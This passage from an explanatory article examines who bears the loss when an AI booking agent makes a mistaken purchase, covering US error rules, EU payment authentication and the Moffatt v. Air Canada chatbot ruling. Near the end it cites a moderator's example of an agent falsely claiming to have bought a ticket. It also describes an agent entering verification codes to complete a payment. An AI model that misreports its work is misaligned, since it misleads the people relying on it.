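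These laws leave open whether a particular purchase counts as the traveller's. The case that it does is strong if the traveller told the agent to book a flight and gave it the means to pay, and weaker if the traveller told it only to search. Even then, a court might well decide that the traveller should bear the risk, because the traveller chose the agent and gave it the login, and the airline had no part in either decision.

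The model law also lets a person escape the result of an error they make while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have used or benefited from it. Sellers can't remove this right in their terms.

The rule was written for someone who types 10 tickets instead of 1 on a website that takes the order immediately. It fits a booking agent badly for two reasons. Most airline sites show a summary page before payment, which gives the buyer a chance to correct the order. The law also refers to an error "made by the individual", but here the traveller's software made it. A lawyer could argue that the agent's mistake is legally the traveller's, because the law attributes the agent's other actions to the traveller,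 but the summary page would still be an obstacle to relying on the rule.

If the rule doesn't apply, the ordinary law of mistake does. A contract is usually hard to cancel over one side's mistake unless the other side knew of it, had reason to know, or would benefit so unfairly that enforcement would be unconscionable. An airline has no reason to suspect that an order for one seat on the following Friday is a mistake. Ten identical bookings within a minute would be more suspicious, so a traveller whose agent kept retrying a payment might have a better claim than one whose agent booked the wrong day.

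Airlines have a defence that shops don't. The Airline Deregulation Act blocks many state-law claims about airline prices, routes and services, and United's 2025 contract has passengers agree to be bound by it. Claims that an airline broke its own contract generally survive, so the contract's wording is particularly important. United's contract now treats the agent's involvement as a breach by the passenger.

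### Payment approval in Europe

European Union law relies more on checks before the payment. Under the second Payment Services Directive, the customer's bank or card company must normally verify an online payment with two of three kinds of evidence: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online purchase, the approval must also be linked to a specific amount and seller, and it becomes invalid if either changes.

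In Europe, Fowler would therefore often have had to approve a request on his phone before Operator could buy the eggs. There are exceptions for payments of up to €30, for sellers on the customer's trusted list and for payments that the provider rates as low-risk. As with Stripe's Link, the approval step also wouldn't stop an agent from buying an airline ticket for the wrong Friday at the right price.

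The rules make overnight purchases harder because a sleeping traveller can't approve a payment. An agent that can read the traveller's messages and enter verification codes, as Instinct can, may be able to complete the payment anyway. But the directive requires customers to take reasonable steps to keep their security details safe, so letting an agent use the codes could weaken the traveller's position in a later dispute.

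If a European payment was unauthorised, the provider must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer usually bears at most €50 of the loss, but this cap doesn't apply if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If the provider didn't require the two-part check, the customer pays nothing unless they committed fraud. The provider must also prove that it authenticated the payment, and a record that somebody used the card isn't necessarily enough to show that the customer authorised the payment.

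It is debatable whether a customer who gives an agent their codes is grossly negligent. A bank could compare it to telling a stranger a PIN, and the customer could answer that they used a widely sold product as its maker intended. If the customer personally approved the payment, the question doesn't arise, because the purchase was authorised even if the ticket was wrong.

European buyers have no general equivalent of the 24-hour rule. The EU's 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases doesn't apply to passenger transport. European buyers are better protected against preselected extras, because a seller must refund any charge added through a pre-ticked box.

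### The airline's chatbot and the traveller's agent

The best-known ruling on a travel company's AI concerns a mistake by the airline's own software rather than by a customer's agent. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the lower fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel.

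Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

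The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't make an airline responsible for a customer's agent. Its reasoning may even count against the traveller, because if a chatbot is just part of the company that uses it, an airline can argue that a booking agent is just part of how the traveller shops. The decision would help a traveller more directly if the airline's software had wrongly told the agent that a ticket was refundable. Even then, the airline could argue that the agent should have read the fare rules, since a program can read them faster than the grieving customer in that case could.

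A traveller might use similar reasoning against the company that makes the agent. At the bankers' panel, the moderator, Chana Schoenberger, described an agent that claims to have bought a plane ticket when it hasn't, and the customer finds out at the airport. The traveller has no contract with the airline and, if nobody charged the card, no payment to dispute. The loss is the price of a last-minute seat, and only the agent's maker gave the traveller false information.

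Users may be able to recover little from the agent's maker under its terms. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's terms for American consumers limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A user who paid $20 a month could claim at most $240, if a court upheld the limit. That is less than the price of the $265 ticket, and much less than a family would need to replace several flights on the day of departure.
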